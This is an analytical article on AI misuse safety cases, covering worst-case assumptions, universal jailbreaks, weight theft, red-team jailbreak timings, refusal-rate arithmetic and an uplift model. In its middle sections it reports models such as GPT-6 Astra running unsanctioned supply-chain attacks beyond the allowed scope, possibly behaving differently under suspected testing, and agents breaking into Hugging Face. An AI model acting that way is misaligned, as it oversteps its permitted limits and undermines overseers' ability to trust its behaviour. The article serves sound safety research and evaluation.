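# Worst-case assumptions in AI safety cases and access restriction as a fallback

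## What a safety case is and where worst-case assumptions enter it

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and offshore installations, and since about 2024 researchers and AI companies have been adapting them to the most capable AI models. Some of these safety cases concern misuse. The developer knows that its model could help someone do great harm, but argues that the risk is small because safeguards such as refusal training, filters and account bans stop users from getting dangerous help.

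Attackers sometimes get past safeguards. A developer can account for this in a safety case by making a worst-case assumption, which means assuming that a failure has happened, however unlikely, and asking whether the risk would still stay within bounds. If the developer assumes that every safeguard fails at once, its only remaining option is to restrict access, either by withdrawing the model or by limiting it to certain customers or tasks. The safety claim then depends on the developer doing so soon enough.

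### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has a single top claim about the whole system. The writer breaks it down into smaller claims, and breaks those down again, until each is narrow enough to be supported by a test result, a calculation or an expert's judgement. For a jet engine, the top claim might be that the engine is safe in passenger service. A smaller claim might be that it survives a bird strike, with records of bird-strike tests as evidence. The safety case also needs an argument connecting the evidence to the claim, which here means explaining why those tests are relevant to the birds the engine will meet in service. Many engineers draw the structure as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of diagram symbols.

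*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The regulation behind them sets a goal and leaves the operator to show how its system meets it, instead of prescribing a method. Under the definition the paper uses, a safety case argues that a system is safe for "a given application in a given operating environment", so a safety case for one use does not show that the system is safe for another.

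For an AI model, the use and the environment depend heavily on who has access. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) say that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and they treat deployment as a matter of degree. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or it can keep them private and let customers send requests through an API, an interface to a model that runs on machines the developer controls. The developer can withdraw access later only if it has kept the weights private.

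### Inability arguments and safeguard arguments

The simplest way to argue that a model will not help people commit some harm is to show that it lacks the ability. Researchers call this an inability safety case. Testers run dangerous-capability evaluations on the model, and if it gives no meaningful help even when it refuses nothing, the argument is mostly complete. The argument can still be wrong, for instance if the testers missed some of what the model could do, and the developer then has to start again. But if the argument holds, an attacker who removes the refusals and filters gains nothing, because the model can't provide the dangerous help anyway.

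Once tests show that the model would be of real help, the developer can no longer make an inability argument. The developer has to argue instead that safeguards hold the ability back, while the ability itself stays in the model for as long as the model is in service. Unlike an inability argument, a safeguard argument therefore has to address how much harm would follow if the safeguards stopped working and what the developer could still do about it. This is why it needs a fallback control, a measure held in reserve for when the main safeguards fail.

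### The example safety case of May 2025

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked through a complete safeguard argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The group included researchers from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In their example, a hypothetical developer offers customers an AI assistant through an API. Without safeguards, the assistant would give real help along some route to large-scale harm. They leave the route unspecified, though several of their lines of evidence mention pathogens. The attacker is a novice "lone wolf" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

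The hypothetical developer has six safeguards. It trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests. It checks customers' identities, so a banned user cannot easily open a new account. Classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, screen each request and each answer. The developer suspends and later bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It pays for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

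The developer tests these measures by hiring a red team, people paid to defeat them. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to harm, and each red-teamer tries to get useful answers to as many as possible. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unsafeguarded model's. It then plots a curve for each red-teamer, relating hours spent evading safeguards to requests fulfilled. The developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to evade the ban to their hours. It doesn't actually ban their accounts, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks.

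The argument needs an estimate of uplift, which is the expected harm with the model deployed minus the expected harm without it, measured for instance in deaths or financial damage per year. To get this estimate, the developer combines the hours the red team spent evading the safeguards with experts' estimates of how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. The developer then compares the uplift with a risk threshold, the level above which it says it will not deploy the model or keep it deployed. Developers' safety frameworks may express these thresholds only in words like "high", which the developer first has to turn into numbers. Clymer and colleagues aim for a safeguarded model whose risk is comparable to that of a less capable model with no safeguards.

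The developer follows three policies for using the estimate. Before release, it evaluates the model and holds it back if the estimated risk is above the threshold. After release, it continues to evaluate the model. The red team keeps attacking, for months if necessary, and may search the internet for new methods or buy them on the dark web with the resources a novice would have. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer corrects the deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

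Clymer and colleagues number the claims of their argument. In plain words, with some of the finer branches left out, they are these:

- C0: The assistant does not raise the risk of a certain class of harms above the threshold.
  - C1: The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one particular route.
  - C2: If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk along that route stays below the threshold.
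    - C2.1: The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month of identifying the danger.
    - C2.2: The evaluations give a cautious upper limit on the risk one month ahead.
      - C2.2.1: The red team's results do not make the safeguards look better than they are.
      - C2.2.2: Nor does the separate test of account bans.
      - C2.2.3: The calculation that turns these results into a level of risk errs on the side of caution.
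      - C2.2.4: There is an upper limit on the risk that would emerge over the next month or more even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.
    - C2.3: The limit on risk one month ahead is, at present, below the threshold.
  - C3: The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is deployed.

The evidence for the safety case's lowest-level claims varies widely in strength. To show that the red team is a fair stand-in for novices, the safety case requires red team members to be more competent than novices on average, to earn large sums for success, and to have no stake in failing, such as equity in the company. An outsider could check these facts. Another claim is that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones. However, the developer patches weaknesses after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours in the test, and only every 24 hours in deployment.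 Faster patching would seem to make the safeguards look stronger in the test. The safety case describes the change as conservative because experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three fulfilled requests a day. If the experts are wrong about that, the claim fails.

### The claims on which the worst case turns

Most of this tree concerns safeguards that work about as well as the red team found. The exceptions are the claims that risk stays bounded if the safeguards suddenly fail (C2.2.4) and that the developer will act in time (C2.1).

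The developer needs worst-case assumptions because its measurements can suddenly go out of date. Once a model is public, far more people look for holes in its safeguards than any red team employs. Many of them mean no harm, but one may find and share a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets the safeguarded model to answer any request as the unsafeguarded model would. The red team's records of how long evasion took would then no longer apply. For C2.2.4, the developer therefore sets its measurements aside, assumes that every safeguard has just failed, and works out how fast the risk would rise. The rise would be gradual because novices need weeks or months to use the model's help to cause harm. In the paper's example simulation, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold.

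Even if risk rises slowly, someone has to stop it, so the argument also relies on the developer's promise to act within a month. Clymer and colleagues say the month is arbitrary and stands in for a cautious estimate of how long a developer would need. The argument needs both the promise and the forecast. Acting within a month is too slow if the harm takes only a few days, and a forecast of three months without serious harm is of little use if the developer spends four months debating what to do.

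The promise is worded differently in the summary and the full argument. In the summary, the month starts when the developer identifies "risk increasing towards the threshold". In the full argument, it starts when the developer identifies risk already above the threshold, which would allow up to a month of the condition that the top claim rules out. Only the summary's wording fits the rest of the tree. C3 also has two wordings, but there the full argument's version is the one that fits. The summary has the safeguards both staying in place and remaining effective, although C2.2.4 covers the case in which they lose their effectiveness. The full argument requires only that the safeguards be kept in place or improved, which can hold even while a universal jailbreak is making them useless.

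Claims C2.2.4 and C2.1 also have the weakest support in the tree. The evidence for C2.2.4 is expert assessment that the simulation's assumptions are cautious. The evidence for C2.1 is the developer's own policies, so the reason to believe the developer will act is that it has said it will. Clymer and colleagues suggest in a footnote that developers practise their response in drills before release. A record of these drills, including response times, would be better evidence than a written policy.

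### How far developers use safety cases

The UK AI Security Institute began a research agenda on safety cases in 2024 and has since published sketches and templates. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, though the evidence they use for Anthropic is its 2024 policy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more tentative practice. It says some developers and outside researchers "have also begun exploring" structured documentation inspired by safety cases.

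OpenAI went further after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on September 28, 2026, it said that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI said the documentation would ideally rise to the level of a safety case, which it called "an aspirational north star", but it doubted that AI safety cases could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

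These guidelines address a model that misbehaves of its own accord, whereas the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues addresses a customer with bad intentions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted, and leave out the deployment of models inside or outside the company. Both include measures in case the first line of defence fails. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants several senior managers, each able to veto the run, to review each safety case. It also wants a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. An automatic pause is a firmer fallback than a promise to act within a month because it takes effect even if the people in charge do nothing.

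The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that full adoption of the guidelines would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice, but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. One of his worries was the habit of listing risks, which can cover only those the writer has thought of. A worst-case assumption partly avoids this problem, because a developer that assumes all its safeguards have been defeated does not need to foresee how.

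By November 18, 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases among other processes, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI describes its protection as defence in depth, meaning that if one layer fails, others help prevent harm, limit the consequences or raise an alarm. Clymer and colleagues make a more pessimistic assumption, since in their worst case no safeguard is left to help. On November 30, News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. Like a safety case, the proposal places the burden of proof on the developer,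 and it would apply across the industry.

### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly begin with a finished model and assess whether it is safe to release, whereas in established practice a safety case begins with the design of a system and continues until its decommissioning. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because there were no crashes in testing. They add that people usually justify using safety cases for AI by citing their record in other industries, and that this justification fails if AI researchers don't also adopt the techniques that produced that record.

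They also criticize how the arguments are constructed. One AI safety case, for cyberattacks, goes directly from evidence to a claim with no reasoning in between. The same criticism applies to the example safety case, which supports its claim about the collapse of safeguards with only the words "expert assessment". Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely approves a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom they cite, goes further. He thinks safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York authors respond that this complaint is an old one in their field and that the solution is to do safety cases properly. Developers would identify the hazards, reduce them step by step, and name an owner who decides whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains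 after everything practicable has been done.

Clymer and colleagues partly answer this criticism. They call a safety case "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", and two of their three policies apply after release. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 extend the idea back to training. The criticism still holds for the earlier part of a model's life, because the example safety case assumes the model already has the dangerous ability. Feakins and colleagues mention changes to training that would limit what a model can do with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a developer made such changes, the model would be less dangerous if its safeguards collapsed, and the developer would have more time to restrict access.

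## Choosing which safeguard failure to assume

A developer that puts a worst-case assumption into its safety case has to specify what has failed. Assuming that every safeguard has failed is too vague, because it leaves open who exploits the failure, whether it happens overnight or over several months, and whether the developer can repair it. These details determine how long the developer has to restrict access. If someone has copied the model's weights, the developer can no longer cut off that person's access.

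### The attacker and the failure

Clymer and colleagues assume a novice attacker with less than $30,000. A novice who wants to cause large-scale harm has nearly everything to learn, so the model could help a great deal, but using that help would take weeks or months. An expert would need fewer answers and less time. The example safety case excludes experts because of its claim C1, that the model can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one route. The evidence for C1 is experts' assessment of dangerous-capability tests. Skilled people still matter in this worst case, because someone else can find a jailbreak and post it online for the novice to use.

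A universal jailbreak gets past most of the safeguards at once. Clymer and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal only if it is automatic or trivial for a person to carry out. Such a jailbreak defeats refusal training and the classifiers, and probably account bans too, because the developer relies on the classifiers to notice the suspicious requests it bans people for. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several protective measures.

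Daily retraining would normally limit the damage. In an appendix, Clymer and colleagues estimate that a novice with a universal jailbreak might get only a few useful answers before the developer trained the model to resist it. Their worst case assumes that the new attacks "remain infeasible to defend against", so the failure lasts until the developer restricts access. The need for a fallback depends on this harsh assumption, because a developer that could count on a patch within 24 hours would rarely have to withdraw the model.

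In the simulation behind claim C2.2.4, the safeguards also fail suddenly. They work as measured until a chosen day and then stop working altogether. A gradual decline is less dangerous because the red team would find jailbreaks more and more quickly, and the developer would see the estimated risk climb. A sudden failure may go unnoticed. If someone finds a universal jailbreak and keeps it secret, fewer people can use it, but the developer also learns of it later, and the developer's month to respond starts only then.

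### Four failures, from mild to severe

The mildest failure is a narrow bypass, which gets a model to do one particular thing that its safeguards should have stopped. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an example. Researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It classed the bypass as minor. As a safety margin, its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, and in Anthropic's view the bypass let through only requests of this kind.

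Anthropic has since published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The comparison with existing tools can change the rating completely, as in Anthropic's hypothetical example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

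A developer that plans only for narrow bypasses covers the failures it will meet most often, but not the case in which a single method unblocks everything. It may also underrate a single very damaging answer. Anthropic's scale addresses this second problem by letting assessors raise a rating, though never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique yielded an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

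A universal jailbreak is worse than a narrower one because it can help an attacker with every step of a long plan. Clymer and colleagues use the term for a method that works on any request and produces answers as good as the unsafeguarded model's. Anthropic uses it for a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, so a method that worked throughout cybersecurity but nowhere else would qualify. A safety case that assumes Clymer and colleagues' stronger version also covers Anthropic's. In both versions, the attacker still has to send requests to the developer's machines, so the developer can cut the attacker off.

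The next failure is a model running with its safeguards switched off, either by mistake or by someone inside the company. Clymer and colleagues treat this as equivalent to a universal jailbreak, because their simulation assumes that a model whose safeguards have failed behaves like the unsafeguarded model. But some safeguards also restrain the model when no user is trying to misuse it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for this effect before the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that testers turned off the model's cyber classifiers, simulated all of its surroundings and asked it to complete a cybersecurity evaluation to see whether it would attack targets outside the evaluation.

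According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local systems were in scope. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

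OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a different impression. In one evaluation, OpenAI planted two tempting targets outside a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did, though OpenAI cautions that two planted targets are limited evidence about other settings. Together with the earlier result, this suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the scenario. A safety case about misuse covers only harm done by users, so it would not address a model that misbehaves on its own. Restricting customers' access would also only partly help with such a model, since the developer's own staff would normally keep running it.

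The most severe failure is the loss of the weights, through theft or deliberate release. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's classifiers and train away its refusals. They can also train it to be better at a harmful task, which could make it more dangerous than the unsafeguarded model the developer tested. The example safety case does not include a simulation of this. Its claim C3 is that the safeguards will stay in place, and its evidence about outsiders is a one-sentence statement that none seems "likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards".

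### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can't ignore this last possibility. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the finished model, meaning they trained it further, in the way they thought a determined attacker would. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and called the method malicious fine-tuning.

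They tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They then compared the retrained models with other open and closed models on dangerous-capability evaluations.

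The retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss raised biological capability slightly at most. The researchers said these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The study supports an inability argument under a worst-case assumption. The argument aims to show that even after an attacker removes every safeguard, the model can't help enough to matter. OpenAI could hardly have argued otherwise, because once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot ban them, patch their copies or withdraw the model, so no fallback exists. OpenAI had better training tools than most attackers, which made the test demanding for its time. But the copies will outlast the training methods of August 2025, so the conclusion has to hold against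 later methods too.

The comparison with other open models also goes out of date quickly. AISI has found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that this finding does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in closed models' abilities. If they do, a developer could cite them to argue that its own release adds little risk, even though the total risk had grown.

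### Why a refusal rate does not bound the worst case

Developers often report the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a rate of 91.5% for Astra on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither rate measures the worst harm that could result from a model in public use.

An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 26 attempts. Against Sol, five attempts would be enough to pass 90%.

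Real attempts are not independent, so the actual risk may be lower or higher than this. The 8.5% could be scattered successes that nobody can repeat, or it could come from a few methods that work every time, in which case an attacker needs to learn only one of them. The second case is much more dangerous, though the refusal rate is the same in both. Even a model that refused 99.9% of test requests could have a universal jailbreak if the one successful method in a thousand worked on every question.

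The result also depends on who wrote the test prompts and which models they targeted. According to Astra's system card, attacker models wrote the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, with instructions to get past earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, to check whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that such prompts make the older models look weak. The tests also can't include attacks that people devise against Astra after its release.

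On the other hand, the card's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that protect the deployed service, so some attacks that succeeded in testing would fail in practice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk.

Another test in the system card comes closer to what a safety case needs. Attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers. OpenAI gives them a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI says that Astra did better than earlier models on this test. A developer using the results would still have to decide how many attempts to allow for, and attackers can make a great many on a public service with millions of users.

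A developer also cannot assume that the next model will be as robust as the last. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's disclosure that it changed how two later models respond to high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

### What red teams have achieved

There is good evidence that skilled people can defeat the safeguards of leading models. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, says that every system the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Several hours is still very short for a safety case that covers months of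 deployment.

Later tests gave similar times. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Indian Express, seems to describe the same test and says that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has examined. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, also co-wrote the example safety case.

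AISI's test of Fable 5 in June 2026 is harder to interpret. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak within hours for single-turn conversations (one question and one answer), and within days extended it to agentic work, in which the model carries out a task over many steps. Yet Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements can be true if AISI's method worked across many steps of a task but on too narrow a range of harmful requests to count as universal. Or Anthropic may have fixed the weakness before release. Anthropic did not claim that the model was secure, and said it was "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

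Professionals achieved these results, and a novice working alone would take much longer. The professionals' times are still relevant, because the failure in the example safety case requires only one skilled person to find a universal jailbreak and share it. The evidence that such a failure would last is weaker. AISI tells companies what it has found, and they try to fix it. After the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 on June 12, the company had a new classifier by June 30 that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases. The failure did not last indefinitely, but fixing it took far longer than the 24 hours allowed for patching in the example safety case.

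AISI's newest result, from December 1, 2026, concerns what an attacker could do with a model once its safeguards were gone. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and told the models to gain control of the network's research section. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

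GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. However, the network was small and had no human defenders, and AISI gave the models more initial access than it intended. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which an estimate of uplift requires. Still, the test shows that these models can do difficult offensive work without supervision, so a developer of such a model could not rely on an inability argument for attacks of this kind.

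### Assumed accidents in nuclear safety and government planning

Nuclear engineers have planned around assumed failures for decades. A design-basis accident is one that a plant must be able to withstand without endangering the public, even if nobody expects it to happen. For American water-cooled reactors, the classic example is a sudden and complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system. The operator must show by calculation that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), even if something else goes wrong in the emergency equipment, such as a generator not starting.

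The example safety case assumes no such additional failure. It assumes that every safeguard has failed but that the developer can still restrict access without problems. Under the nuclear rule, it would also have to assume some fault in the restriction. For example, the manager with the authority to withdraw the model might be unreachable, or a cloud company that also offers the model might be slow to switch it off. If risk stayed below the threshold even then, the safety case would be considerably stronger.

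Two nuclear accidents show how safety planners can choose the wrong assumption. Before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, safety analysis had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The accident began with minor faults and a valve that stuck open, and the operators misread the leak. An AI developer that prepares only for a total collapse of its safeguards could similarly mishandle a narrow bypass. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami was more than twice as high as the 5.7 metres the operator had planned for, and it disabled most of the emergency generators at once.

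British government planners use a less extreme standard. The National Risk Register, a public list of the most serious emergencies the country might face, describes each risk by its reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the event after planners have discounted highly unlikely variations. By this standard, a safety case should assume a universal jailbreak, since red teams keep finding them. Weight theft is harder to classify because its likelihood depends on how well the developer protects the weights. To exclude theft, a developer would need evidence about its security, and the example safety case contains none.

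### The objection that worst-case assumptions raise false alarms

Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations with too many cautious assumptions will end up "crying wolf" and burden AI companies unnecessarily. Government planners face the same problem. In July 2009, Britain's worst-case planning figure for swine flu was 65,000 deaths, but the pandemic killed fewer than 500 people there. Although the figure was never a forecast, such a large gap makes the next warning harder to believe.

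How much the assumption burdens a developer depends on what the developer does with it. Calculating how fast risk would rise after a collapse inconveniences no one. Holding back a useful model because the calculation was too pessimistic is a burden, and so is withdrawing one after a bypass that did little harm. By Anthropic's account, the suspension of Fable 5 is an example of the latter, since the government's order followed a bypass that gave users nothing they could not get from weaker models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, though it reports that US government researchers who tested the safeguards before and after the change found them extraordinarily strong.

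Making the safeguards themselves more cautious also causes more false alarms, which affect ordinary users every day. Fable 5 launched with a larger safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model, and the classifier that Anthropic added in June blocks additional harmless coding requests. A worst-case assumption could reduce false alarms, because a developer that can show it would have months to react to a universal jailbreak has less reason to block every doubtful request.

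The objection is therefore mainly a reason to separate the failure a developer plans for from the evidence it acts on. A developer can plan for a universal jailbreak and still respond to a narrow bypass with a patch. It would need an agreed way to tell the two apart quickly, which Anthropic's draft scale is meant to provide. But the scale is a poor guide to total risk because it rates one jailbreak at a time, although Anthropic allows assessors to raise a rating when several weaknesses combine into something worse.

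### The objection that they are not the worst case

One could also object that the assumption in the example safety case is too mild, because it leaves out experts, who may gain a great deal from the most capable models. Anthropic's scale gives its highest score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, which is the kind of help the example safety case sets aside. OpenAI reports that Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. A model that can do this would save even a professional a lot of work, and claim C1 would probably be false for it.

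The simulation may also underestimate the number of attackers. It assumes that news of a universal jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt to cause harm, but a widely shared jailbreak might well attract people who would not have tried otherwise.

Fast attacks are a more serious problem because they can make the fallback useless. Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of safety case is difficult to justify where a few requests could lead to significant harm, and they leave fast attacks as an open question. In AISI's December test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours. The developer in the example allows itself a month, which is about 47 times as long. At $168 a run, a novice's $30,000 would also pay for more than 170 attempts. Breaking into one small simulated network with no human defenders is far from large-scale harm, and a real attacker would have to get into a network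 and avoid its security team. But if even a small fraction of such attacks succeeded, a developer that took weeks to restrict access would be too late to prevent them.

A developer that assumed something worse, such as an expert with stolen weights, would have no fallback to analyse. It makes more sense to choose the failure separately for each route to harm. For a novice who needs months of help, a universal jailbreak that lasts indefinitely is a demanding assumption, and restricting access could still work. For attacks that take hours, the developer has to withhold the dangerous capability from most users before any failure occurs. OpenAI did something like this with Astra when it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

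## Calculating the risk with safeguards and without them

A developer that assumes a universal jailbreak still has to work out how much harm would follow, and whether the model was safe enough before the jailbreak appeared. Clymer and colleagues do both with an "uplift model", a short set of equations that turns expert estimates and red-team results into expected harm per year. Developers can manage without one if evading the safeguards clearly takes a novice longer than the assistant's answers would save, because experts can then see that the risk is low.

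### The inputs and the equations

In the uplift model, success depends on time. A novice who works longer on an attack is more likely to succeed, and an assistant helps by letting the novice get further in the same time. Safeguards cancel some of that help, because the novice has to spend time on jailbreaks and replacement accounts. The developer needs these inputs:

- $a$, the expected number of attempts per year
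- $D$, the expected damage per successful attempt, for instance in deaths
- $f_T(t)$, the distribution of how long novices persist, which shows how attempts divide into short and long ones
- $p_{\text{none}}(t)$, the chance that an attempt lasting time $t$ succeeds without AI
- $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$, the same chance with the unsafeguarded model
- $Q$, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unsafeguarded model
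- $E(r)$, the total time a novice needs to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests

Experts estimate the first four by judgement. For $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $Q$ they also use the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. Only $E(r)$ comes from the red team.

The risk without AI, and the risk with the safeguarded model, are then:

$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

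$$R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Each integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. For every possible length of attempt, the developer multiplies the share of attempts that last that long by their chance of success, then adds up the results. Multiplying the average by $a$ gives successes per year, and multiplying that by $D$ gives damage per year. The uplift is $R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$.

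In text versions of the paper, the formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ contains $p_{\text{pre}}$, the unsafeguarded model's curve. This must be a slip, since Clymer and colleagues define $R_{\text{none}}$ as the risk when no assistant is deployed. A developer who used the formula as written would subtract the unsafeguarded model's risk from the safeguarded model's, so any safeguard that worked at all would make the uplift negative.

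The remaining curve, $p_{\text{post}}$, is the chance of success with the safeguarded model. Nobody estimates it directly. The developer gets it by shifting the unsafeguarded model's curve:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

A novice who makes $Q$ requests a month to the unsafeguarded model needs $r/Q$ months to make $r$ requests. With safeguards, the same requests take $E(r)$ longer but help the novice just as much. The novice therefore reaches the same chance of success later.

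Evasion time varies from person to person, so $E(r)$ is a random variable and the developer has to average over its whole range. A developer that used only the average evasion time could overlook the few people who find a jailbreak in the first week and then work almost as if there were no safeguards.

### An invented example

Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, with these chances of success:

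| Length of attempt | Attempts per year | Without AI | Unsafeguarded model | Safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 60 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Three months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Twelve months | 10 | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

Without AI, the 30 three-month attempts contribute 0.03 successes and the 10 twelve-month attempts contribute 0.10. The total is 0.13, or about one success every eight years. Subtracting this baseline from the other two totals gives an uplift of 0.73 for the unsafeguarded model and 0.08 for the safeguarded one.

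Let $D$ equal 1, so that harm is measured in successful attacks, and let the risk threshold be 0.20, or one additional success every five years. The developer could then release the safeguarded model but not the unsafeguarded one. If the safeguards failed, the uplift would rise from 0.08 towards 0.73.

In the table, a novice who spends twelve months with the safeguarded model has a 1.5% chance of success. Assuming straight lines between the table's points, a novice using the unsafeguarded model reaches 1.5% after about 4.1 months. The safeguards therefore produce a shift of nearly eight months at this level of risk.

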